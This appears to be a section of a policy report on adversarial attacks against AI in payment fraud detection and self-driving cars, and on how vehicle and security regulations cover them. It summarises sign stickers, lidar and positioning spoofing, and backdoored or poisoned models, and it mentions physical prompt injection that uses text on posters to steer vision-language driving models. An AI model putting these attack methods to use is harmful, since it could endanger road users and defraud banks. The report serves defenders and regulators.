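Besides a low fraud rate, the rules require a risk analysis that looks for signs such as unusual spending, an abnormal location, malware and known fraud patterns. An auditor with expertise in IT security and payments must check the method, the model and the reported fraud rates every year, and an outside auditor must do so in the first year and at least every third year after that. The audit would be a good time for a test with realistic adversarial examples, but the rules do not require one. EU lawmakers agreed in November 2025 to replace the directive with a new regulation and directive, and the existing rules remain in force until the new ones apply.

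Strong authentication seems to reduce fraud. The EBA and ECB found that fraud rates for card payments were about 17 times higher when the other party was outside the EEA, where strong authentication may not be compulsory, than when the payment was domestic. Other differences between these payments could explain part of the gap.

### Explaining a refusal without helping a fraudster

Explaining why a payment was declined helps honest customers, but it can also help thieves avoid detection. If the bank says that the delivery address was new and the amount was above €300, an honest customer can call to confirm the order, but a thief can buy something for €290 and send it to the cardholder's own street.

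The conflict goes deeper than careless wording. One popular way to explain a model's decision is to name the smallest change that would have reversed it:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = \text{"approve"}$$

Here *x* is the refused payment, δ the change and *f* the model's decision. An attacker would define the smallest adversarial example in the same way. A bank that automatically gave such explanations would be computing attacks on its own model and giving them to anyone who asked. Whether the person is attacking the model depends on how they use the explanation. An applicant who pays off a debt becomes a safer borrower, while one who lies about their income only looks like one.

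The law requires much more explanation for credit than for payments.

| Decision | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a loan or credit card application | The lender must give the specific main reasons, or tell applicants that they can ask for them | The applicant can ask for an explanation if the lender assessed their creditworthiness automatically |
| Refusing a single card payment | Credit law generally requires no reasons | The bank must report the refusal and, if possible, the reasons, unless another law forbids it |
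| Blocking a card or account | The lender must usually give reasons if it closes a credit account that is in good standing | The bank must give reasons for blocking a card, unless this would compromise security or another law forbids it |

The American duties come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which excludes most refusals to authorise a purchase at the point of sale. The European duties come from consumer credit law and the payment directive. The directive has a security exception that lets a bank withhold its reason for blocking a card when an explanation would help a criminal. Laws against money laundering sometimes forbid an explanation. For example, an American bank that reports a customer's suspicious activity to the authorities is not allowed to tell the customer about the report.

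EU data protection law applies in any field. When a company makes a decision entirely by computer, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, that person can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. A refused purchase of €40 would rarely count as serious, but a closed bank account might. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a woman who had been refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The company had to explain in plain terms how it had used her data, and a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims that its method is a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

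Lenders therefore cannot keep everything secret, which matters most when a fraud check is part of a credit application. A lender that suspects a false identity must still give an honest reason if it refuses the loan. American rules ease the problem somewhat, because the lender must name the factor but need not explain how that factor affected the decision. For example, it can cite "length of employment" without saying how many years would have changed the decision.

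The distinction between changeable and unchangeable fields suggests how much a bank can safely reveal. Telling someone that their account is too new is of little help to a thief, because nobody can quickly make an account older. Naming the amount, the shop or the device is riskier, because a thief can change them. A bank can give such details after the customer has proved their identity through another channel, and it can leave out exact thresholds. Secrecy is only a partial defence, since a thief with enough stolen cards can find a threshold by trial and error.

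## Autonomous driving: attacks through the road and the rules for vehicles

A self-driving car processes whatever its sensors pick up on the road, so an attacker can feed its models an input by putting a sticker on a sign or aiming a laser at the car. This requires no account, password or network connection. By contrast, a thief probing a bank's fraud model has to send payments, and the bank records each one.

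### From the sensors to the wheels

Most driverless cars work in four steps. First, cameras take pictures, radar measures distances with radio waves, lidar measures them with laser pulses, and a satellite receiver estimates the car's position. Perception software then combines the data from these sensors (sensor fusion), finds and labels objects, and tracks them over time. It also refines the car's estimated position, often by comparing lidar measurements with a stored map. Next, planning software predicts how other road users will move and chooses a path and speed. Finally, control software turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration.

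An error early in this chain can pass through all the later steps. If perception misses a stop sign, the car may drive into the junction even if planning and control work perfectly.

| Target | What an attacker could do from outside | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Alter a sign, project an image or display a text | The car misses a sign or brakes for a pedestrian who is not there |
| Lidar | Send false laser pulses or set up a mirror | The car detects a phantom obstacle, misses a real one or misjudges its position |
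| Satellite receiver | Broadcast a false radio signal | The car misjudges its position |
| Planning | Place real objects, such as cones, in the way | The car stops or takes another route |
| Control | Nothing directly, without access to the car's internal network | – |

The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment by the EU's member states, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers 107 risks. One of the 14 top risks is that an attacker changes how a car drives "through adversarial techniques". National experts rated this risk's impact as critical and its likelihood as medium, the highest combination any risk received.

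### Altered signs

The best-known attack on road signs, the black and white stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, dates from 2018. Their stickers had to work from different distances and angles and in different light, unlike the digital attacks in the SecMLOps experiment. Researchers usually achieve this by optimising a sticker over many simulated views:

$$\max_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\, L\big(f(t(x+s)),\, y\big) \Big]$$

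Here *x* is the sign, *s* the sticker, *f* the model and *y* the correct label. Each *t* is one way the sign might look to the camera, for example from 30 metres away in the shade. The attacker looks for the sticker that gives the highest average loss *L* over all these views. The sticker can be any colour, so the usual perturbation budget does not apply. The attacker must still limit its size and, if they want to avoid suspicion, how odd it looks.

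A hiding attack stops the model from detecting a real sign, while an appearing attack makes it detect a sign that is not there. In 2020, researchers embedded a road sign in an advertisement on a digital billboard, which made a car's driver-assistance system suddenly stop the car in the middle of the road. They also made the same system brake for an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road, as the NIS Cooperation Group reports.

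These attacks fooled real products, but researchers tested only a few. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported an early successful attack on the sign recognition in a commercial car. Its results could not show how many other cars would misread signs in the same way.

### Sign attacks on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested this on four 2023 and 2024 car models, all from best-selling brands in the US. They chose hiding attacks on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both.

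The team used three published attacks: RP<sub>2</sub> (the method of Eykholt and colleagues), SIB and FTE. The cars' software was secret, so the team designed each attack on two substitute models and hoped it would transfer to the cars. They tested 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign, with three drives each. The drives took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

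| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations tested | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP<sub>2</sub> (2018) | 18.9% | 10 | 1 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 10 | 1 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 10 | 0 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 30 | 2 (6.67%) |

Both successful combinations hid a stop sign from the same car, and they worked in all three runs. The attack with the best published record failed on every car. Poor copies of the attacks are unlikely to explain the failures. The team had to rebuild all three attacks because nobody had published the code, but the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better against the substitute models.

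The result is reassuring for most of these cars, but a sticker hides a stop sign from one popular model every time. That is a serious defect whatever the average across cars, because an attacker who knows which model is vulnerable can target it. Wang and colleagues reported the defect to the manufacturer.

The test may have missed some moderately successful attacks among the 28 failures, because an attack that works half the time would still fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. The low speed probably also helped the cars by giving their cameras far more chances to spot the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph.

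The team estimates that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure is better read as an upper limit, because it counts every car sold by five brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

### Memory and the gap between model and vehicle

Wang and colleagues think the success rate is low partly because many cars keep detected signs in memory. In a separate test, they placed a sign in each car's view for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking usually drops an object within about three seconds.

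With this memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember it. An appearing attack has to work only once. If a car has *n* separate chances to detect a sign, and the attack fools the model with probability *q* each time, the chances of success are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = q^{\,n}, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-q)^{n}$$

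With *q* at 50% and five chances, a hiding attack succeeds 3.1% of the time and an appearing attack 96.9% of the time, but averaging over single images would give 50% for both. An attack that hides the sign from the model 90% of the time would succeed only 12% of the time against a car with 20 chances. The formula assumes that the chances are independent, but a sticker that works at 20 metres probably also works at 19, so hiding attacks should do somewhat better than this.

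When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from about 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. But memory makes appearing attacks easier. A false sign that flashes briefly on a billboard could stay in the car's memory until the car has passed it. Carmakers presumably added the memory to keep the display correct when a lorry blocks the view, but it also changes the system's security without changing the model.

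Memory does not fully explain the results on the four cars, though. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, and the car that two attacks fooled has memory. Differences between the cars' secret models and the substitute models probably matter at least as much. A carmaker should not rely on memory as a defence, and a tester cannot predict a car's weaknesses from a public model.

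The test also measured what the dashboard displayed, not how a car drives itself. A robotaxi that misreads a stop sign may still slow down, because it may also have the sign on its map and watch the traffic at the junction. Sensor fusion offers limited help, because lidar and radar can measure a sign's shape but usually cannot read it.

### False lidar and positioning signals

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and measures how long the reflection takes to return, which is about 67 billionths of a second for an object 10 metres away. An attacker can aim a laser at the sensor and send false pulses at the right moments, so that the lidar records objects that are not there or misses real ones. In 2025, researchers showed that this works from 110 metres away on vehicles driving at 60 km/h, according to the NIS Cooperation Group. At that speed, a car covers the distance in less than seven seconds.

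*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes a simpler method that needs only flat mirrors. If a mirror 20 metres ahead of a car reflects the laser pulse sideways onto a wall 15 metres from the mirror, the lidar records an object 35 metres ahead, because it calculates positions as if the pulse had travelled straight. The lidar also misses anything directly behind the mirror, because the pulse never reaches it. The researchers measured these effects in real experiments and showed that they disrupted Autoware, an open-source driving system. The researchers also used a simulator to test many mirror arrangements safely.

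False lidar signals can also mislead a car about its own position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) calculated where on a route the match between the lidar scan and the map was most fragile, then spoofed the lidar there. In experiments on ground vehicles, the attack caused errors of more than 4.2 metres in three popular positioning methods, more than the width of a typical lane.

Streets with many buildings and other landmarks used to be harder to attack because the real measurements outweighed the false ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcomes this by moving the false points over time in a pattern that the matching software accepts as real motion. The attack succeeded much more often than earlier ones in urban areas and indoors.

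They also propose a defence that uses the car's inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. These sensors need no outside signal, so a laser cannot falsify their readings. If the lidar data suggest that the car has slid two metres to the left but the inertial sensors recorded no such movement, the software can reject the lidar's estimate. In the experiments, this check detected the attacks and reduced the position error.

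Inertial sensors cannot replace lidar for long, because their errors build up. A constant error *b* in the measured acceleration leads to a position error of *bt*²/2 after *t* seconds. If *b* is 0.05 metres per second squared, the position error is about 0.6 metres after 5 seconds but 90 metres after a minute. Inertial sensors can therefore stand in for lidar during a short attack, and during a long one they give the car time to stop safely.

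False satellite signals work in a similar way. The attacker broadcasts a signal that imitates those from the satellites, and the receiver calculates the wrong position. A car that also uses lidar and a map should detect that this position conflicts with its other data, but one that relies mainly on satellites may not.

Whether any of these attacks causes a crash depends on the rest of the car. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, traces each one from the sensor to the accident. Hiding an object from the lidar leads to a collision only if the lidar outweighs the other sensors in fusion, the deception continues without a break, and the planning software then makes a mistake. For example, if the attack deceives the lidar 90% of the time, fusion follows the lidar in half of those cases, and planning fails to avoid the object in 40% of those, the overall success rate is 18%, compared with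 the 90% that a paper testing only the lidar would report.

### Driving models that read text

Some newer driving systems, like some medical ones, use vision-language models, which may cope better with unusual situations, such as a police officer directing traffic. These models can also read, so an attacker could influence them with text on a poster, a van or a T-shirt. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers this kind of attack, which resembles hiding instructions in medical scans. A car cannot ignore all text either, because it has to read signs such as "Road closed".

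Printed patches are another threat to these models. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compares several camera-only systems in CARLA, a driving simulator. In these closed-loop tests, the system's decisions move the simulated car, which changes what the camera records next. This is a better test than still photographs because it shows whether an error lasts long enough to matter.

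The attacker in these tests cannot see inside the model and estimates the gradient by trial and error:

$$\nabla L(s) \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(s+\sigma u_i)\, u_i$$

The program adds *n* small random patterns *u<sub>i</sub>*, scaled by σ, to the patch *s* and checks how much each one increases the loss *L*. Patterns that increase it more get more weight in the next version of the patch. This takes many queries, which are easy to run on open-source models in a simulator, but an attacker on a real road cannot put up hundreds of posters and watch how one company's cars react to each.

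Real attacks would therefore depend on transfer between models, as they did for the four commercial cars. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether patches transfer between driving models. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (October 2026) combines transfer with coherence over space and time, the two requirements on which many earlier sign attacks failed. The evidence for vision-language models still comes mostly from research models and simulations. Nobody seems to have repeated Wang and colleagues' test on commercial cars that use these models.

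### What has happened on public roads

According to the NIS Cooperation Group, there was no recorded attack directly on the AI in a car as of January 2026. It adds that such an attack would be hard to prove because the systems are so complex. Accident statistics would not show whether a car ran a stop sign because its model was weak or because someone had put a sticker on the sign and later removed it.

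People do interfere with driverless cars, but with cruder methods. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This exploits a sensible software rule against driving with an object on the bonnet, and it requires no knowledge of machine learning. Crowds burned robotaxis in San Francisco in 2024 and in Los Angeles in 2025.

Human drivers could also exploit self-driving cars' caution. In October 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed standards for optional blue-green lamps that show when a car is driving itself. One public commenter said that drivers who see the lamps might cut in front of such cars, expecting them to brake (Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*).

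Driverless cars also make serious mistakes when nobody is attacking them. In July 2026, NHTSA warned developers of a clear pattern of cars obstructing police, firefighters and ambulances, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Some cars failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke or traffic cones. An attacker could recreate any of these scenes with equipment from a hardware shop, so tests with flares and cones may be at least as useful as tests with optimised stickers.

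Network attacks have a stronger record, although most of the dramatic ones were also demonstrations. In 2015, researchers took remote control of a vehicle's steering and brakes, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Incidents outside the laboratory have mainly been thefts or leaks of data from manufacturers' servers. Carmakers should therefore rank network attacks and simple physical interference above adversarial stickers in their threat models, much as hospitals should worry first about ransomware.

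### What sets driving apart

An autonomous car has to make decisions in a fraction of a second. At 50 km/h, it travels almost 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. It must act on the information it already has, whereas a bank can ask a customer for a code and a hospital can ask for a second opinion.

Nobody can check every decision a self-driving car makes. Robotaxi companies in the US and China had about 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. If each car updated its plan ten times a second, the fleets would make 80,000 decisions a second. Remote staff can help a car that has stopped, but they cannot approve every movement. In cars that only assist a driver, the driver is supposed to catch the system's mistakes, which requires paying attention.

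The harm from an attack on an autonomous vehicle is physical and immediate. Nobody can undo a collision, whereas a bank can refund a payment and a doctor can sometimes correct a diagnosis. False alarms can also injure people, because a defence that brakes whenever two sensors disagree might cause a rear-end crash on a motorway.

Finally, all the cars in a fleet usually run the same model. A sticker that fools one car will probably fool every other car in the fleet that passes it, but only at that place. A backdoor in the model is more dangerous because an attacker could trigger it in thousands of cars at once. Another of the EU's top risks is that a hostile state could tamper with a driving system during training so that it misbehaves in a specific situation or on command.

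A shared model also helps defenders. If ten cars brake needlessly at the same billboard, the operator can notice the pattern, warn the rest of the fleet and send an update. A hospital with one scan reader has no comparable warning system.

### UN Regulations 155 and 156

The main vehicle rules come from a United Nations forum in Geneva, and the EU makes them binding for new vehicles. UN Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity. A manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system. The manufacturer must then assess the risks to each vehicle type, protect against them and test the protection. An approval authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle before the manufacturer can sell that type. The manufacturer must keep monitoring its vehicles for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

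The process in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is domain-specific but resembles the general process in SecMLOps. It differs mainly in having an annex that lists threats and countermeasures for vehicles. Under the regulation, manufacturers have to consider everything in the annex and "any other relevant risk".

The annex only partly covers attacks on sensors. It lists false satellite positioning messages, interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for which its example is a magnet next to a gearbox sensor. It does not mention altered road signs, projected images, adversarial examples or poisoned training data.

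The NIS Cooperation Group reads the annex more broadly. It says the list explicitly covers the manipulation and spoofing of sensor inputs, and that manufacturers must show that they detect and prevent such attacks. That reading is reasonable for a laser aimed at a lidar but strained for a sticker, because the camera works properly and records what is there.

The listed countermeasures suit these attacks even less well. The vehicle must verify that positioning messages are authentic, which works for signed messages from other cars but not for ordinary civilian GPS signals, which carry no signature. The annex prescribes security controls for systems with remote access against sensor interference, but these would not stop a laser. The regulation does require another suitable measure if the listed one is not enough, so a manufacturer could use the inertial check that Nagata and colleagues propose.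 The annex itself suggests comparing different sources of information for some kinds of falsified data.

Regulation 155 also sets no minimum level of resistance to adversarial examples. The authority tests whether the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented, concentrating on high risks. If the manufacturer leaves altered signs out of its assessment, the authority may never test the vehicle against them.

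UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have a certified management system for software updates, which must be reassessed at least every three years. In practice, they have to sign updates, control versions and be able to return a vehicle to a safe state. These measures protect a driving model on its way from the manufacturer to the car, but if the model was already poisoned when the manufacturer signed it, the update system would deliver the backdoor to the whole fleet.

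The NIS Cooperation Group acknowledges this weakness for suppliers under pressure from a foreign government, who can bypass many of the required controls through normal updates. The group concludes that the approval rules, which lawmakers wrote mainly for traffic safety, do not sufficiently reduce this risk.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

The same UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, but they are not yet in force. The UN notified member countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. It will count as adopted six months later, on about 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object (United Nations (2026)). The underlying 1958 agreement has 62 parties, so blocking the draft would take at least 13 objections. That seems unlikely, since the countries that voted in June were unanimous.

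Countries that apply the regulation will accept each other's approvals. The US, Canada and China are not parties to the 1958 agreement, but they voted for an identical set of rules under a separate 1998 agreement, which does not include mutual recognition.

The regulation relies on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026)). Manufacturers also need a safety management system. They must test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor the vehicles after sale, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarizes the parallel rules.

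A safety case can cover threats that no list mentions. An assessor could ask what happens if someone covers a stop sign, shines a laser at the lidar or hangs a misleading poster, and the manufacturer would have to answer with evidence. But the manufacturer largely chooses what to test, which is also the weakness of the EU's draft standard for the AI Act.

The regulation also excludes systems that only assist a driver. It would therefore not cover the four cars that Wang and colleagues tested, or most cars on the road today. Those cars still come under Regulation 155, whose list of threats does not include altered signs.

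### ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO/PAS 8800

Manufacturers use technical standards to apply these rules in their engineering. ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles, is usually used with Regulation 155, where it is listed as an example of the knowledge assessors need. Engineers who follow the standard identify what they have to protect, describe possible attacks, and rate the potential damage and the feasibility of each attack. Feasibility can depend on the time, expertise, knowledge, equipment and opportunity an attacker needs.

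This works better for driving than FRAME's general questionnaire, which does not cover cost or concealment. A printed sticker would score as highly feasible because it is cheap and the attacker can put it up at night. Designing one that reliably fools a secret model would take more expertise, as the tests on commercial cars suggest. However, the standard covers a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems and does not specify how to test a neural network against stickers or how often the network may fail.

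ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. A PAS is a preliminary document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It calls for developers to show that errors in an AI component do not create unreasonable risk, and it covers training data, testing and monitoring. It starts from the mistakes a model makes rather than from an attacker who looks for them, so a manufacturer that follows it should find out that its model struggles with dirty signs but might not search for the worst possible pattern of dirt.

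The two documents complement each other, but companies often give them to different departments. The security team may treat the model's accuracy as a safety issue, and the safety team may treat stickers as a security issue.

### The US position

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, rather than going through an approval procedure like the European one. NHTSA can order a recall if a vehicle is found to be unsafe. None of the federal standards covers cybersecurity, for which NHTSA has published only voluntary advice.

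Federal rules for driverless cars are still at an early stage. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles (Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)). In July, it announced a three-year, $5 million partnership to develop the first national performance standard for these vehicles (Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026)). Its proposed changes to the brake and lamp standards mostly remove requirements that make no sense without a driver. A performance standard could include a test with altered signs, but NHTSA has not announced such a test.

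Congress has concentrated on where vehicles and their software come from. The Connected Vehicle Security Act would ban Chinese cars and, starting with the 2027 model year, connectivity and automated driving software from Chinese-controlled suppliers. The House of Representatives has scheduled a vote for the week of 9 December 2026, and the Senate would still have to agree (*US lawmakers agree on bill to ban Chinese cars* (2026)). The bill would make the Commerce Department examine the risks of Chinese lidar but would not ban it outright, according to Land Line's *Cybersecurity concerns fuel OOIDA’s support for Connected Vehicle bill* (2026).

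A ban on suppliers addresses deliberate backdoors, which are hard to find by testing. The EU's risk assessment also recommends reducing dependence on high-risk suppliers. But this approach does not prevent roadside attacks, because a sticker can fool an American model as easily as a Chinese one. It also does not stop someone from poisoning a trusted supplier's training data.

The table compares how the rules deal with three kinds of attack.

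| Rule | Altered sign | False lidar or positioning signal | Poisoned model or update |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Not listed, but may count as another relevant risk | Partly listed | Lists tampered updates and supplier parts, but not poisoned training data |
| UN Regulation 156 | No | No | Protects updates in transit, but not against a model poisoned earlier |
| UN automated driving regulation (not yet in force) | If the safety case includes it | If the safety case includes it | If the safety case includes it |
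| ISO/SAE 21434 (voluntary) | If the manufacturer's analysis includes it | Yes, as an attack on a vehicle system | Yes, but without tests for poisoned models |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (voluntary) | As a possible cause of model errors | As a possible cause of model errors | Through checks on training data |
| US federal rules | No specific requirement | No specific requirement | Only through limits on foreign suppliers |

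### Is a manipulated sign a cybersecurity matter?

Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as a condition in which vehicles are "protected from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". On a narrow reading, a sticker on a road sign is not such a threat, because it touches no component, sends no message and changes no code. Similarly, turning a signpost round to mislead human drivers is an offence in most countries, but nobody would call it a cyberattack.

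On a broad reading, the attack's effect is what counts. The attacker exploits a weakness in the car's software to control the car's behaviour, as a hacker does, but through the camera. The regulation defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat can exploit, and a model that misreads a sign because of a few stickers has such a weakness. This is the better reading if the stickers work only because of how the model processes images, but it is less convincing if the attacker just covers the sign, since a human driver would miss it too.

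A car has to drive safely even when signs are dirty, faded or hidden behind branches, so a misread sign is a safety matter. ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any fault in the equipment, covers this weakness, while ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electronics. But ISO 21448 leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards, so identical marks on a sign could fall under one standard if rain caused them and another if an attacker did.

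The distinction matters because safety and security engineers count risks differently. Suppose one stop sign in 100 is damaged, and one in a million damage patterns makes the model miss the sign. The chance of meeting such a sign by accident is one in 100 million, which a safety engineer might reasonably accept. An attacker who finds the pattern can print it and stick it on every stop sign in a district. The probability then depends on the attacker's intentions, which traffic statistics cannot measure.

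Under the current texts, a manipulated sign is a safety matter, though safety methods tend to underestimate it. It is also a cybersecurity matter only if the manufacturer or the authority interprets the texts broadly. In practice, neither team might address it, because the safety team would dismiss the pattern as too rare and the security team would find no compromised component.

A manufacturer can close this gap by testing altered signs once and using the results in both its safety case and its cybersecurity assessment. The tests should cover simple tampering as well as optimised stickers, and should measure the whole vehicle's response. Regulators could make this the norm without a new law, because Regulation 155 already provides for a common interpretation when authorities disagree. A short note that altered signs and projected images count as relevant risks would be enough to put them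 in every manufacturer's assessment.

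## How general standards are adapted to sectors

Standards bodies keep a general standard, the parent, and derive versions of it for particular industries or technologies, so that each industry doesn't have to start from scratch. Each version adds facts that the parent leaves out, such as whether a driver can correct a car's mistake or what a bank must tell someone it refuses a loan.

### Baselines, tailoring and overlays

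NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers any information system. No organisation needs every control in it, so NIST provides three baselines, which are ready-made selections of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. Moderate impact means serious harm short of death or life-threatening injury, which count as high impact.

Tailoring means adjusting a baseline to a particular system. An organisation drops controls that do not apply, adds others, and fills in the blanks that NIST leaves in many controls, such as how often to review access rights. An overlay is a published set of such adjustments that many organisations can reuse. According to NIST, an overlay can fit controls to a technology, a type of system, a mission or an operating environment. A hospital that uses machine learning to read scans might start from a baseline, apply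 one of NIST's AI overlays, and then tailor the result to its own network. The AI overlays will be voluntary, so the hospital could use only the parts it finds useful.

### One control in the overlay for predictive AI

The overlay for predictive AI is so far an outline that NIST (2026) issued for a workshop in January. To build the overlay, NIST matches the attacks in its taxonomy with controls from the catalogue, identifies the controls that an organisation should already have under the moderate baseline, and adjusts the selected controls for AI. The outline gives 11 worked examples, including RA-05, which requires organisations to scan their systems for vulnerabilities.

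| Part of RA-05 | General catalogue | Outline for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Scan for vulnerabilities and deal with the results | Unchanged |
| Frequency | A blank for the organisation to fill in | At deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals based on risk |
| Advice on scope | Ordinary IT components | Also machine learning frameworks, specialised libraries, changing computing resources and model files |
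| Linked attacks | None | Targeted poisoning and model poisoning |

The new frequency suits machine learning better than a fixed monthly scan, because retraining can change a model between scans. But NIST does not define a "significant" change. A bank that retrains its fraud model every week might scan after every retraining or after none, depending on how it reads the word. A version for finance could settle this, for instance by counting any retraining on new payments as significant.

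Vulnerability scanning is only loosely related to data poisoning. A scanner compares software with a list of known flaws, so it could find an outdated library through which an attacker might reach the training data, but it would not detect 500 wrongly labelled medical scans in that data.

RA-05 is the only example in which NIST fills in a blank. The other ten change only the explanatory text, and none changes the requirement. Five of the 11 controls are already in the moderate baseline. This is consistent with the pedestrian detector, where most controls were also ordinary IT security. However, an early outline may have started with the easy cases.

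The outline gives little guidance on how well a model should resist evasion. One control it links to this attack concerns quality metrics, which can include benchmarks for resistance to known attacks. Organisations set these metrics themselves and should not deploy a model that misses them. NIST lists 48 more controls and enhancements that it may include, from differential privacy to automatic voltage controls for power supplies. Adversarial training is not among them, but this could change because NIST has asked for suggestions of controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

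### Overlays divided by kind of AI

NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, AI agents and AI developers, but none for hospitals, banks or carmakers. Models that read medical scans, detect fraud or detect pedestrians would all come under the predictive overlay. A hospital that also used a chatbot would add the generative overlay, since NIST intends organisations to combine overlays.

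This division makes sense if a system's controls depend more on its technology than on its industry. That is largely true of access rights for training software, which a hospital and a bank need for the same reasons, but less true of attack tests. The outline's two use cases are software that predicts equipment failures and software that screens job applicants. Neither would lead a tester to put stickers on a road sign or to work out which fields of a payment a thief can change.

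The assumed level of harm is a bigger difficulty for medical imaging and autonomous driving. NIST assumes that the AI system has moderate impact and that the organisation has applied the moderate baseline. Missing a tumour or a pedestrian can kill someone, which suggests the high level. A hospital or carmaker would then have to work out for itself how the overlay fits a stricter baseline. NIST intends to revisit the assumption and has asked for alternatives.

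An industry could add its own overlay. NIST's guide to industrial control systems, SP 800-82, contains one for equipment such as pumps and power plants, which even a vulnerability scan can disrupt. A similar overlay for medical imaging could keep the AI controls, change the baseline and specify tests with altered images.

No AI overlay is finished yet. NIST (2025) released a concept paper in August 2025 and hoped to issue the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began that October. In its January outline, NIST moved the draft to between April and June 2026 and planned final versions of all volumes for 2027, if resources allow. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed nothing newer than the outline when the agency updated it on 20 October 2026.

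NIST has also started work on something closer to a sector version of its AI Risk Management Framework. In April 2026 it began a profile of the framework for critical infrastructure, according to Market Realist's *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment*. The US government counts health care, finance and transport as critical infrastructure, so the profile could cover all three fields, but it would still need adapting to each.

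### The AI framework for financial services

On 19 February 2026, the US Treasury announced the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which adapts NIST's general framework to the operations, rules and consumer protection duties of finance (U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*). More than 100 financial institutions helped develop it, and the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, published it.

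NIST's framework has three levels: functions, categories and subcategories. The Cyber Risk Institute's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* explains that the finance version adds a fourth, control objectives, which come with sample controls and evidence. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) traces one objective from the top level to the bottom one.

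| Level | Code | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Function | GV | Govern: the organisation has a culture of risk management |
| Category | GV-1 | Policies and processes for AI risks are in place and work |
| Subcategory | GV-1.1 | The organisation understands, manages and documents its legal duties |
| Control objective (new) | GV-1.1.1 | It finds the laws, contracts and sector rules that apply, builds them into its policies and operations, and checks compliance as they change |

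There are 230 control objectives: 81 under "govern", 47 under "map", 59 under "measure" and 43 under "manage". Each has five sample controls and four examples of evidence, for a total of 1,150 sample controls and 920 examples. The guide that contains them is more than 400 pages long.

A bank first fills in a questionnaire about matters such as the business impact of its AI, its suppliers and the sensitivity of its data. The answers place it in one of four stages of AI adoption, and the number of objectives that apply rises from 21 at the first stage to all 230 at the last. This spares small banks a lot of work, but the stage describes the whole organisation, not the danger to a single model. A bank with little AI could be placed in an early stage even though criminals test its fraud model every day.

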